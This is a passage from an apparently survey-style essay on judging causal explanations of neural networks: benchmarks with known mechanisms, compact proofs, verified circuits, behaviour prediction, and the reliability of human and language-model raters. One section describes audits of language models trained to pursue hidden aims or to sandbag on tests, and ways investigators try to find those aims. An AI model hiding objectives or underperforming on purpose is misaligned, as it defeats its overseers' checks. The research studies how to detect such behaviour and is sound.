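| It claims that an intermediate variable causes the output, but it doesn't | detected | detected | detected |
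| It is wrong only about a state that no input produces | detected | detected | detected |
| It claims that an intermediate variable doesn't cause the output, but it does | missed | detected | detected |

None of the scores that compare only ordinary behaviour, sensitivity to inputs or information content detected all six errors consistently.

### Why interchange accuracy missed some errors

IIA misses the omitted resource and the backup route because it never intervenes on parts the explanation leaves out. In the case of the wrong intermediate value, the real system computes m = 2x and then m + 3, while the broken explanation computes m = 3x and then (2/3)m + 3, so both return 2x + 3.

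With a source input of 5, the system's m is 10 and the explanation's is 15. After an interchange intervention, the system returns 10 + 3 = 13 and the explanation returns (2/3) × 15 + 3 = 13. The outputs agree for every pair of inputs because each model receives its own value of m, and IIA compares only the outputs. CAE instead sets m to the same number in both models. If that number is 6, the system returns 6 + 3 = 9 and the explanation returns (2/3) × 6 + 3 = 7.

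But m = 3x is an error only because the map sets the explanation's m equal to the system's m. If the map multiplied the system's m by 1.5, the same explanation would be exactly right. CAE therefore tests the explanation and the map together, and it detects a mismatch in a variable's units only if the map fixes those units.

The results in the last two rows of the table are the opposite of what we should expect. In the final experiment, the system computes m = 2x + 1 and then 1.5m + 0.5, but according to the explanation, the output comes directly from x. Replacing m in a run on 1 with its value from a run on 3 changes the output from 5 to 11, while under the explanation it should stay at 5. An ordinary interchange intervention should therefore expose the error. In the other experiment, the error concerns a state that no input produces, so swaps between ordinary runs shouldn't expose it. Méloux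 and colleagues don't explain these results. The cause may be how their software chose what to swap, so the results are weak evidence about IIA in general.

In the experiment with the unreachable state, m can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, but inputs produce only 0 and 2. The two explanations disagree only about what would happen when m is 1, and Méloux and colleagues count one of them as broken. Researchers who prefer interchange interventions, because these use only values that really occur, could reasonably reply that both explain the system equally well.

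### How many interventions it takes

For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to separate the right explanation from the broken one almost every time. The gas needed more interventions because its simulated pressure varies more from run to run. When the gene network was noisy, working from the bottom up took longer than working from the top down. The irrelevance test slowed detection in the experiment with the unreachable state because its random changes sometimes raised the error of the correct explanation too.

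Rare errors also take more interventions to detect. Méloux and colleagues compiled networks that rank lists of up to 15 numbers and tested a false explanation that fails only if the first number is the smallest. With n different numbers, this happens in one of every n lists. They calculated that about 2.5n interventions would detect the error 95% of the time, and the experiments closely matched this. A list of 15 therefore takes about 38 interventions, whatever the size of the network. Rarer errors need more, so 30 interventions may not be enough for an unfamiliar system.

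Another reason not to rely on it is that these results come from comparing the scores of a right explanation with those of a wrong one. A researcher studying a new network has one explanation and no correct version to compare it with. They have to judge the explanation from its score alone, which requires a threshold and preferably a confidence interval.

### What people supplied

Méloux and colleagues reject human judgement as a substitute for a known mechanism, because people may prefer a plausible explanation to a faithful one. Their benchmark still depends on people in several ways.

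The reference explanations are accepted by consensus. There is little room for disagreement about the Tracr network and the circuits, because someone built them to work that way, but the ideal gas law is only approximately true, and only under some conditions. Méloux and colleagues found that its CAE was about 0.02 in a thin gas and rose steadily as they packed the particles closer together. The refined law stayed accurate at higher densities, but both had failed completely by about nine times the starting density. The score can therefore show where a law stops working even when experts agree on the law.

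People also wrote the maps and decided which differences to ignore. When Méloux and colleagues compared the processor's levels, they left out two bits of its status register because one is unused and the other only reflects how the processor saved the register. If they had included these bits, every instruction that affects the register would have seemed to contradict a correct explanation. Engineers can check both reasons against the chip's design, so leaving the bits out is a judgement about the processor rather than about whether the resulting score looks right.

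The thresholds have less independent support. Méloux and colleagues converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1, then required correct explanations to score at most 0.10 and broken ones at least 0.15. They chose these thresholds based on the benchmark's results. A stricter test would set the thresholds first and then apply them to systems contributed by other people. Méloux and colleagues suggest community contributions and blind evaluations for later versions of the benchmark.

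None of this amounts to checking each explanation against an expectation. The designers expected the broken versions to fail, but the thirty scores could contradict that expectation, and many did. Reber's argument applies better to the choice of what to break, because a score can pass every test in the benchmark and still miss a kind of mistake that nobody thought to include.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge one such mistake, that CAE doesn't exclude maps researchers have made complex enough to pass. This is also the problem behind the triviality theorem. They require each low-level variable to belong to at most one high-level variable. Applied to individual neurons, this rule would exclude the look-up map for addition, but also the rotations that DAS finds. If researchers instead apply it after a change of coordinates, it allows both the rotations and the look-up map.

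### From built systems to trained language models

A score that works on built systems can be trusted on a trained language model only if the two are alike in three ways. The tests on built systems must include the kinds of errors found in wrong explanations of the language model. The map between the explanation and the network must be about as reliable in both, although researchers know it in a built system and have to search for it in a trained one. The parts of the network outside the explanation must also behave similarly when a test disturbs them.

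The benchmark gives little direct evidence on any of this. Its only neural network is the compiled one, and the map for that network covers only the input numbers and the output ranks, with no intermediate variable. In most of the benchmark's ten systems, the map either includes each part or sets it aside as internal. This leaves no parts for the irrelevance test to disturb, so the evidence for that test comes mainly from the small experiments.

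An example from *Parasite Features* gives some reason to think the test would help with trained networks. A rotation mixed an unused gender neuron with the direction that controls "is" and "are", so gender seemed to determine the verb. Under this false explanation, the rotation's second coordinate is irrelevant. But overwriting it would change the number that controls the verb, so the explanation would fail the test. With the correct direction, only the gender neuron is left over, and overwriting it would not affect the verb.

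An explanation of one behaviour in a real language model leaves out far more of the system. For example, an explanation of how the model chooses between two names doesn't cover how it recognises words or keeps track of grammar, which happens in the same layers. If researchers replaced all the activity outside the explanation with noise, the model would probably stop writing sensible text, so even a correct explanation would get a high error. They could use activations from similar sentences instead, as causal scrubbing does. But that is a milder test than the one Méloux and colleagues evaluated, so researchers would have to repeat the check on known systems.

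The results for circuit searches also suggest caution, because a method's rank on built networks may partly reflect how people built them. Gupta and colleagues describe their collection, InterpBench, as a worst case, arguing that a method that fails on such small networks will not work on the largest language models. Attribution patching did poorly on InterpBench, but when Mueller and colleagues tested trained language models, attribution methods were among the best, along with methods that learn which parts to switch off. The contrast isn't clean, because a refined version of attribution patching did well on InterpBench too, and the methods tested on trained models were scored by faithfulness instead of against a known circuit.

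Mueller and colleagues found that DAS was the best method for locating variables in trained models, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that participants in a shared competition later that year substantially improved scores on the same benchmark by using non-linear methods. Researchers could check whether the better scores came with more accurate locations if the network's mechanism were known, but on a trained network they face the non-linear representation dilemma again. The hidden test data make pure memorisation less likely but don't resolve the dilemma.

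A more convincing test would use networks trained on many tasks at once, with a known mechanism for one of them. Gupta and colleagues propose building networks with several mechanisms. They also propose fixing variables in subspaces instead of whole attention heads, which would allow a direct test of DAS. Language models trained to pursue a hidden aim are closer to ordinary ones, but researchers know only the aim, not the activations that carry it out. Until a score has passed tests on networks with overlapping variables and many other tasks, a low CAE on a language model is evidence that an explanation has passed a demanding test, but the error rate of that test is known only for the built systems.

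## Judging a causal model by proof, prediction or practical use

Nobody knows the full mechanism of an ordinary language model, so researchers can't check an explanation of it against a known answer. They can still test whether the explanation does something that a wrong one would probably fail to do, such as shorten a proof about the network, predict the network's behaviour in new situations, or help someone find a fault in it. None of these tests requires anyone to judge whether a variable's values look right.

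### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation of a network to prove that its accuracy is at least a certain percentage. They write a program, the verifier, that calculates this percentage from the network's weights and the explanation. The steps of the calculation form the proof, so less computation means a shorter proof. One explanation is better than another if it brings the percentage closer to the true accuracy or makes the proof shorter.

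Two verifiers need no explanation of the network. One runs the network on every input and counts the correct answers, which gives the exact accuracy but takes far too long for any realistic network. The other always returns 0%, which takes no time and is a valid lower bound on any network's accuracy. A good explanation makes it possible to prove a bound above 0% in less time than it takes to run every input.

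In the addition example, checking every input takes 1,000 runs. Suppose L3 receives only the first two numbers, and a researcher claims that its activation depends only on their sum. The verifier computes L3 for all 100 pairs and confirms that pairs with the same sum, such as (1, 3) and (2, 2), give the same activation. The rest of the network then needs 190 runs, to combine each of the 19 activations with each of the ten possible third numbers. The proof takes 290 partial runs instead of 1,000 complete ones. A claim that L3 depends only on the difference between the two numbers would fail the check, because (1, 3) and (2, 4) have the same difference but give different activations.

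The verifier checks every claim it uses, so a false explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't raise it above the true accuracy.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP, and on average they answer 99.92% of sequences correctly.

According to the explanation, the head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it gives weight to. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's weight by about 3.4. For the sequence [10, 12, 3, 11], the head gives about 73% of the weight to 12, 21% to 11, 6% to 10 and almost nothing to 3, so the transformer answers 12.

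| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Calculations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million sequences | 99.9% | 141 trillion |
| Use part of the explanation | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use all of it | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Use all of it, without one mathematical refinement | 34.9% | 2 million |

The proof with the 95.3% guarantee checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. Because the head's output is a weighted average, results on these sequences can be used to prove results for the rest. For example, if a transformer is right on every sequence that ends in 11 and contains 12 and at most one of 10 and 3, it must also be right on [10, 12, 3, 11].

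The shorter proofs also use the claim that a number's weight depends only on its size. The head's real weights deviate slightly from this, and the guarantee has to cover the most damage those deviations could do, so it falls to 70.2%. But the shorter proofs scale better. If the numbers went up to 127 instead of 63, trying every sequence would take about 32 times as much work, the 95.3% proof about 8 times and the shorter proofs about 4 times.

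The guarantee also seems to measure how accurate the explanation is. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was higher for transformers whose weights fitted the explanation more closely. For one group of proofs, closeness of fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee between transformers.

However, the method grades an explanation by two numbers, the strength of the guarantee and the number of calculations, and doesn't specify how to weigh them. The choice between a 95.3% guarantee from 34 million calculations and a 70.2% guarantee from 2 million depends on what somebody wants the proof for, but not on what anyone expected the head's weights to be. Reber asked whether any procedure validates an intervention without a person judging what the result means. A compact proof grades an explanation without such a judgement, although it doesn't involve interventions.

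### Comparing rival explanations

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied compact proofs to a disagreement about how neural networks combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 possible rearrangements, so 14,400 pairs to combine. Earlier researchers had published two different explanations of such networks, one based on matrices that represent the rearrangements and the other on sorting the rearrangements into classes.

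Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that the matrices shuffle a small fixed set of vectors, a structure that neither earlier explanation included. A verifier based on this structure guaranteed accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, and it ran three times faster than trying every pair. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

This is a better way to settle the dispute than asking which explanation sounds more natural, but it has two weaknesses. The team that proposed the new explanation also wrote the verifiers for the old ones, and somebody else might have found a better proof for those. The guarantee was below 95% for more than half of the networks. The explanation may be incomplete for them, or the verifier's worst-case assumptions may have been too pessimistic, and it's impossible to tell which from the percentage alone.

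### Why the proofs haven't reached language models

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any causal explanation of a network for accuracy and simplicity, but researchers have so far managed this only for very small networks. Gross and colleagues chose sequences of four numbers because longer ones would have made the brute-force comparison impossible. Even in a one-layer transformer, they could barely shorten the part of the proof about copying.

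The main obstacle to proof is that small errors add up. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which raises or lowers a result by 0.01. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. But a proof has to cover the worst case, in which they all go in the same direction and the total is 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the transformer's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. One possible solution is to replace proofs with less certain arguments about what typically happens.

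A proof also needs a precise statement. There is a formula for "the largest of four numbers" but not for "a truthful answer", so somebody would first have to define the correct answers. Even then, a guarantee of accuracy on ordinary inputs wouldn't cover the effects of interventions.

### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a different kind of statement, about circuits in networks that classify images. A circuit may agree with the full network on every image that researchers tried and disagree when a few pixels change slightly. Hadad and colleagues therefore require agreement on every possible image near the ones they tried:

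|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ for every image z within a distance ε of a tested image

Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same image to both. They then use existing software to prove that no nearby image makes the two outputs differ by more than δ. Testing images one by one could not establish this, because there are infinitely many. To find the circuit, they start with the whole network and remove one part at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds.

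When the same search used ordinary testing on sampled images instead of proof, only 19.2% of the resulting circuits for the MNIST digits agreed with the network on all nearby images. On three other image collections, the figures were 9.5%, 27.6% and 46.5%. The circuits found by proof all agreed, because the search kept only those the software had verified. They were slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons on MNIST compared with 12.6, and took about ten minutes each to find, compared with a third of a second. The software can't yet handle the largest models.

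A network can have more than one proven circuit. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x1 and x2, in which a network combines the outputs of its parts with "exclusive or" (xor) and always returns x2. One part outputs x2, so it is a valid circuit by itself. Another part outputs x1, and a third outputs "x1 xor x2". Combining these last two also gives x2, and both are needed. Both circuits provably produce the right output, but they calculate it differently.

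### Axioms that cover internal states

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, set stricter conditions, in the form of four axioms. Researchers must supply two translations, one from the network's activations to the high-level model's values and one back again. In the addition example, the axioms would work like this:

1. **The whole calculation so far must match.** Translating L3 on [1, 3, 5] must give 4, the high-level model's value of S1.
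2. **Each step must match by itself.** If we translate the network's state before a step and apply the high-level rule, the result must match the network's next state.
3. **The high-level model must be able to replace the calculation so far.** If we compute S1 = 4 by hand, translate it into an activation and write it into L3, the network must still return 9.
4. **The high-level model must be able to replace each single step** in the same way.

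An interpretation satisfies an axiom approximately if it fails on only a small share of inputs. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on a transformer trained on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether conditions such as "A or not B" can all be true at once. They concluded that the transformer first reads the conditions and then checks them against different combinations of true and false values.

They also compared a simpler interpretation with a more complex one. The simpler one matched internal states less accurately, with an error rate of 0.309 against 0.182, but reproduced outputs more accurately, with 0.0029 against 0.0128. Someone who checked only outputs would therefore choose the interpretation that describes the internal states less accurately.

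Under the axioms, researchers must still decide which kind of error matters more and how much error to accept. The axioms also depend on the translations. If L3 holds 1 and 3 separately, a translation that adds them would still produce S1 = 4 and pass. Palumbo and colleagues treat whether people can understand an interpretation as a subjective question, separate from these error rates.

### Predicting behaviour in new situations

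Researchers can also test a causal model on results that they didn't use to build it. Suppose they found S1 in the addition network by swapping L3 alone. The high-level model also predicts the result of swapping in L3 and L1 from two different sources. If the base is [1, 3, 5], S1 = 9 comes from [4, 5, 6] and w = 8 comes from [2, 2, 8], the network should return 17. If they write down 17 before running the network, no one's opinion affects whether the prediction is right.

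In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested something similar on a larger scale. They predicted whether Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer unfamiliar questions correctly, but not which answer it would give. They took high-level models from earlier studies of five tasks and used distributed alignment search (DAS) to locate the variables in Llama.

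In one task, the language model must determine whether an item's price lies between two limits. The high-level model has one variable for whether the price is above the lower limit and another for whether it is below the upper limit. The familiar questions use dollars, and accuracy fell from 96% to 91% when Huang and colleagues changed the currency format, for instance by using a lira sign.

Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, has three steps:

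1. Run the language model on a new question and record the activations that should hold the variable.
2. Copy these activations into runs on several familiar questions that the language model answers correctly.
3. Count how often the output is what the high-level model predicts for the copied value.

Huang and colleagues predict a correct answer if most of the swaps work, because the language model has then probably computed the variable in its usual way. They measured success as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

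| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Language model's own confidence | Probe on the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency format | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Completing a sentence with a name, new language | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Recalling facts, new language | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.808 |
| Exam questions, distracting text added | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |

Confidence here means the probability that the language model assigned to its own answer. The table shows the best of several ways to calculate it. Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 changes that Huang and colleagues tried.

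On the familiar price questions, the probe outperformed counterfactual simulation (0.955 versus 0.907). With the new currency format, the probe fell to 0.627, while the simulation fell only to 0.856. The probe had apparently learned to use signals that correlated with correct answers in the familiar questions but had little to do with how the language model reached those answers.

It is less clear how much of this success is due to the high-level model. When Huang and colleagues trained a probe on the causal variables instead of the last token, it scored 0.693 after the currency change, not much better than the last-token probe's 0.627. Most of the improvement on this task therefore came from using swaps instead of a probe. A stricter test would repeat the simulation with a rival high-level model to see whether the rival's predictions are worse.

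People chose the high-level models and the changes to the questions, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such models usually rely on prior knowledge of the task. They also deliberately picked changes that made the language model less accurate. But after these choices, they scored each prediction by whether the language model answered correctly. Expecting a variable to have other values would not have changed the scores.

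### Right predictions from the wrong variables

A causal model can predict outputs well and still describe the network's internal workings badly. The exam questions cover subjects from abstract algebra to international law, and nobody has a detailed account of how the language model answers them. The high-level model for this task described little more than the questions' multiple-choice format, yet its predictions scored 0.810 with distracting text.

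In the addition network, the mixed variables C and D predict every output and the result of every interchange intervention as well as S1 and w do, so no new prediction can distinguish the two pairs.

Conversely, Huang and colleagues found locations in early layers that had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) close to 100% but were poor at predicting whether the answer would be correct. They think the language model easily computes these variables whether or not it answers correctly. For example, it might register both price limits and then make a mistake in the comparison. Poor prediction at a location therefore doesn't prove that the variable is somewhere else. Huang and colleagues suggest using prediction as an additional test to choose between locations with similar IIA.

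Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee control either. Joshi and colleagues point to cases in which a probe is very accurate, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction doesn't reliably change what the language model does.

### Searching for a planted aim

A causal model should also help people do something better than they could without it. One way to test this is to train a language model to pursue a hidden aim and ask investigators who don't know the aim to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Later work in the same format includes *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studies models that deliberately underperform on tests.

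*AuditBench* (2026) turned the exercise into a benchmark with 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An automated investigator questions a model over several turns and then tries to name its behaviour. Researchers can give the investigator different tools and compare how often it succeeds with each. Some tools only send prompts to the model, while others analyse its activations.

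The investigator succeeded most often with tools that organise the questioning but don't look inside the model. This is evidence against assuming that investigations succeed because of interpretability. The information from inside the model may still have been right, because the investigator sometimes made poor use of a tool that pointed to the right behaviour. The benchmark is at best an indirect test of causal models, since a tool can analyse activations without including a model with variables and rules.

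To find out what a causal model contributes, researchers have to compare investigators who have it with others who don't. Suppose the first group finds the hidden aim in 35 of 50 neural networks (70%) and the second group in 33 of another 50 (66%). With samples this small, the margin of error on the difference is about 18 percentage points, so the causal model may not have helped.

A third group of investigators would make the test stricter. They could get a causal model with the same variable names, but with each name attached to a random direction. A variable name like "flattery" might by itself give an investigator the right idea. If the third group did as well as the first, the benefit would come from the names, not from the causal model being correct. Edits at random attention heads exposed an earlier mistake in the same way.

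In these exercises, the people who train the model to have a hidden aim decide what the right answer is. A person or program still has to judge whether "it agrees with whatever the user says" is close enough to "it flatters the user". The judge must understand both descriptions but needs no expectation about any variable's values. However, an investigator can name the aim without knowing how the model carries it out, so a correct answer doesn't test an account of the mechanism. An aim that arises by accident in training might also be harder to find than one that somebody planted.

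### Pragmatic interpretability

In 2025, some researchers argued that usefulness should be the main standard for interpretability. Joshi and colleagues describe this approach, called pragmatic interpretability, as improving methods against measurable proxies instead of trying to explain a model's behaviour from its internals. A proxy is a stand-in for the real goal, such as the number of planted aims that investigators find. Joshi and colleagues add that earlier researchers had already proposed judging interpretability by what people can do with it.

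This view is worth taking seriously because it is hard to identify a single explanation even for a tiny network. If several explanations are equally useful for a purpose, someone with that purpose doesn't need to know which is right. Proxies also give a clear result that can contradict researchers' hopes, as *AuditBench* did for tools for inspecting a model's internals.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy may not carry over to other situations. They mention circuits whose removal suppresses a behaviour on the test questions but which are unreliable on other inputs. They want researchers to state which causal quantity they are measuring and under what conditions the result should hold elsewhere, because readers can't infer either from a high score on the proxy.

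In the price questions, for example, a team that wanted to detect wrong answers and used the familiar dollar questions as its proxy would have chosen the probe over counterfactual simulation, but the probe does worse when the currency format changes. A pragmatist could reply that the team should have included other currencies in the proxy. That would help, but only with changes that somebody thinks of in advance. If the team knows which activations the language model uses for the comparison, it has a reason to expect one method to hold up better, even under changes that nobody has tried.

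The person who wants the tool chooses the proxy. For a purpose such as detecting wrong answers, the score doesn't depend on whether any variable looks right, but it supports only a claim about usefulness. That is enough for a team that wants to flag unreliable answers about prices. If the team also wants to claim that the language model compares the price with each limit separately, it still has to test that claim with interventions.

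## Making human judgement explicit and repeatable

Researchers can check by arithmetic whether a price lies between two limits, but someone has to judge what counts as helpful. Reber wants researchers to make such judgements openly, so that others can repeat and correct them.

### Reber's remedy

His proposal comes to four steps:

1. Define the variable in plain language, for example "answers the user's question and includes any warning the user needs" instead of just "helpful".
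2. Ask a language model whether each text fits the definition. Anyone with the same language model and the same definition can then measure the variable.
3. Have people label samples of the texts and interventions, to check that the measurements mean what researchers claim.
4. Publish the definition and the labelling procedure, which Reber considers more important than publishing the code.

Reber suggests that anyone who disagrees audit a hundred samples, but this audit can miss rare errors, just as random intervention tests can. If the language model mislabels a kind of text that makes up 1% of the collection, there is a 37% chance that none of the hundred samples are of that kind. Auditors therefore also need to deliberately include difficult texts.

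### How RATE corrects for imperfect rewrites

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) put part of this into practice in *RATE*. They wanted to know how much an attribute of a text, such as its length or sentiment, changes a reward model's score. Comparing the average scores of texts with and without the attribute isn't enough. If negative film reviews also contain more typos, the comparison mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of typos.

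The quantity they want is the average treatment effect:

ATE = E[ R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0)) ]

Here x is the prompt and R is the score. The texts y(1) and y(0) are the same answer with and without the attribute, and are otherwise identical. Nobody has such pairs, so Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite each text with the opposite attribute and change nothing else. GPT-4o still made other changes, and in particular it usually corrected typos.

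They measured the resulting bias with an attribute that should have no effect, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. The first rewrite switched the attribute and the second switched it back, with these scores for two of the reviews:

| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
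| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

With a single rewrite, we subtract the consonant version's score from the vowel version's. The first review gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 and the second gives −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0. The average is −1.0, so starting with a vowel seems to lower a review's score by one point.

RATE compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original. The differences are −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 and −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1, and their average is −0.05. Rewriting removed the typos from both versions of the first review, so they no longer affect the comparison. As Reber and colleagues added more typos in the full experiment, RATE's estimate stayed near zero, while the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly negative.

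RATE is provably correct on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on which way it switches the attribute, and those changes must affect the score by the same amount whether or not the text has the attribute. The first assumption would fail if GPT-4o added extra sentences when making a review positive but not when making it negative. RATE's estimate of the effect of sentiment would then include the effect of the extra length.

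Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. When Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several leading reward models, they found much smaller effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the simple comparison of averages gave. They suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly due to biased measurement.

Reber and colleagues admit that the quality of the rewrites is "ultimately a subjective judgment", although they found it fairly easy to judge by reading them. They used reading mainly to check that the intended attribute had changed, which required someone who understands "positive" to confirm that the reviews became positive. They write that reading is less effective at detecting unintended changes, which they identified by comparing scores before and after two rewrites. Nobody had to judge whether an effect of −1.0 looked right, because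 the test used an attribute whose effect should be about zero. RATE therefore supports Reber's fourth step, about the meaning of variables, better than his fifth, about the whole causal model.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers who label samples need to know how well the raters agree, and a plain percentage can be misleading. Suppose two raters each mark 50 of 100 replies as helpful, and they agree on 80. If they had marked replies at random in these proportions, they would still have agreed on about 50. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

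κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Researchers conventionally call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate.

Now suppose each rater marks 90 replies as helpful and they again agree on 80. Chance alone would give an agreement rate of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.82)/0.18, or about −0.11. The raters never agree that a reply is unhelpful, so their labels would be useless for studying what makes a reply unhelpful.

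### Language models as raters

Some language models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 language models with human raters on 1,994 items. The average kappa between two people was 0.801, and 27 of the language models reached a comparable level. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a language model checked chatbot replies against a written list of violations. Kappa was 0.76 between people and 0.71 between the language model and the people.

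Averages can hide large differences between variables, though. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) used a majority vote of three language models to rate replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Agreement with the human consensus, measured by kappa, was 0.74 overall, but 0.97 for whether the reply failed to refer the user to help and 0.34 for whether it embellished. Researchers therefore have to validate each variable separately.

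The result also depends on what researchers compare the language model with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a model that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. In another study it covers, Claude Opus 4.6 validated medical concepts with a kappa of 0.78, which fell to 0.24 when researchers altered the concepts. This is a serious problem for causal research, because researchers often need labels for texts they have just altered.

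A second language model can't simply replace a human check. In *NormasTCU* (2026), people and language models rated how relevant Portuguese documents were to a search. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.63 to 0.91 among the language models, but was mostly between 0.41 and 0.60 when they were compared with people. The highest figure came from one language model answering two versions of the prompt. The language models also tended to give higher ratings than people did, and agreement among models doesn't reveal a bias they share.

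### How raters can agree and both be wrong

Psychologists distinguish between reliability, which means that repeated measurements agree, and construct validity, which means that they measure the intended property. An intelligence test that mostly measures vocabulary could give very consistent scores. Similarly, two raters who call every message containing "please" polite would agree perfectly, but both would mislabel "Would you please stop wasting my time?" as polite.

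*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a case in which researchers wanted to count the false statements that AI agents asserted while working together. The language model that checked the agents counted any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. An agent that wrote "my teammate got 12, which is wrong" could therefore have the 12 counted against it. Three capable language models gave the same misleading result when researchers scored their labels in the original way. Better raters would not have helped, because they would still have been answering the wrong question.

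Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose a test for this kind of error. A valid rater should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the property being rated unchanged, and change it when a small edit alters that property. Stability alone is not enough, because a rater that always gave the same verdict would be perfectly stable. The researchers tested seven language models in four subject areas. Those that were stable under irrelevant edits averaged 0.945 for stability but only 0.319 for responsiveness to relevant edits.

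Human labels can have similar problems. Chen and colleagues found that a method using only the surface form of the texts could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public collections, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons.

People still have to decide which edits change the property. Chen and colleagues had human annotators decide, and set the required level of agreement at 0.75 in advance. Each judgement is about a pair of short texts, so it is easier to check than a judgement about whether a whole causal model seems right.

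### Automatic descriptions of neurons and features

Researchers also use language models to describe what parts of a network respond to. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* automated both writing these descriptions and evaluating them. GPT-4 read texts on which a neuron was active and wrote a short description of what the texts had in common. It then used only this description to predict the neuron's activations on a set of texts, and a program scored the description by how well the predictions correlated with the real activations.

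OpenAI did this for all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 descriptions, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the top 0.6% of descriptions were often wrong about when the neuron was active, and that intervening on these neurons had little or no effect on how the network handled the concept in the description.

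Most current work describes sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. Since there can be millions of these features, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced tests that take less compute. In detection, a language model gets the description of a feature and picks out the texts that activate it. In fuzzing, the model gets texts with highlighted tokens and predicts whether those are the tokens that activate the feature.

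The choice of score affects which descriptions pass. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds only to pets. If the score is recall, the share of the neuron's active examples that the description covers, then "animal" and "pet" both get a perfect score, because recall doesn't penalise "animal" for also covering wolves.

People can repeat these evaluations, but with mixed results. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini and three people used descriptions to predict when features would be active. Their predictions matched 97.3% of the time, but the resulting scores correlated at only 0.74. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a language model and three psychologists reviewed 723 candidate features. The language model kept 286, the psychologists kept 138, and both kept 103. They therefore agreed on 505 features, or 70%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement,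 is only about 0.31.

Some researchers already publish rating rules of the kind Reber wants. *From Input to Output* (2026) includes a five-point scale for how well the evidence supports the link between what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output. A 3 means the link is plausible but weakly supported, and a 5 means it is specific, strongly supported and free of obvious contradictions. The human raters didn't see the language model's scores.

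### The same scores on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether high interpretability scores show that a network has learned the features described. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights, then scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

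The scores had some meaning, since they fell to about chance in a control where each occurrence of a word entered the network as a new random list of numbers. In an ordinary random network, "small" always enters as the same numbers, so the autoencoder can find a feature that responds to it. In one such network, all the examples that most strongly activated one feature contained "small", and the language model described the feature as covering adjectives of size. The description matched the examples, although the random layers had learned nothing about size. It was also too broad, since the examples gave no reason to include "large".

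Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. This number rose in later layers of the trained models, as it should if features become more abstract, but not in the random ones. They claim that a high average score is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders find something real in trained networks, not that the autoencoders find nothing real there.

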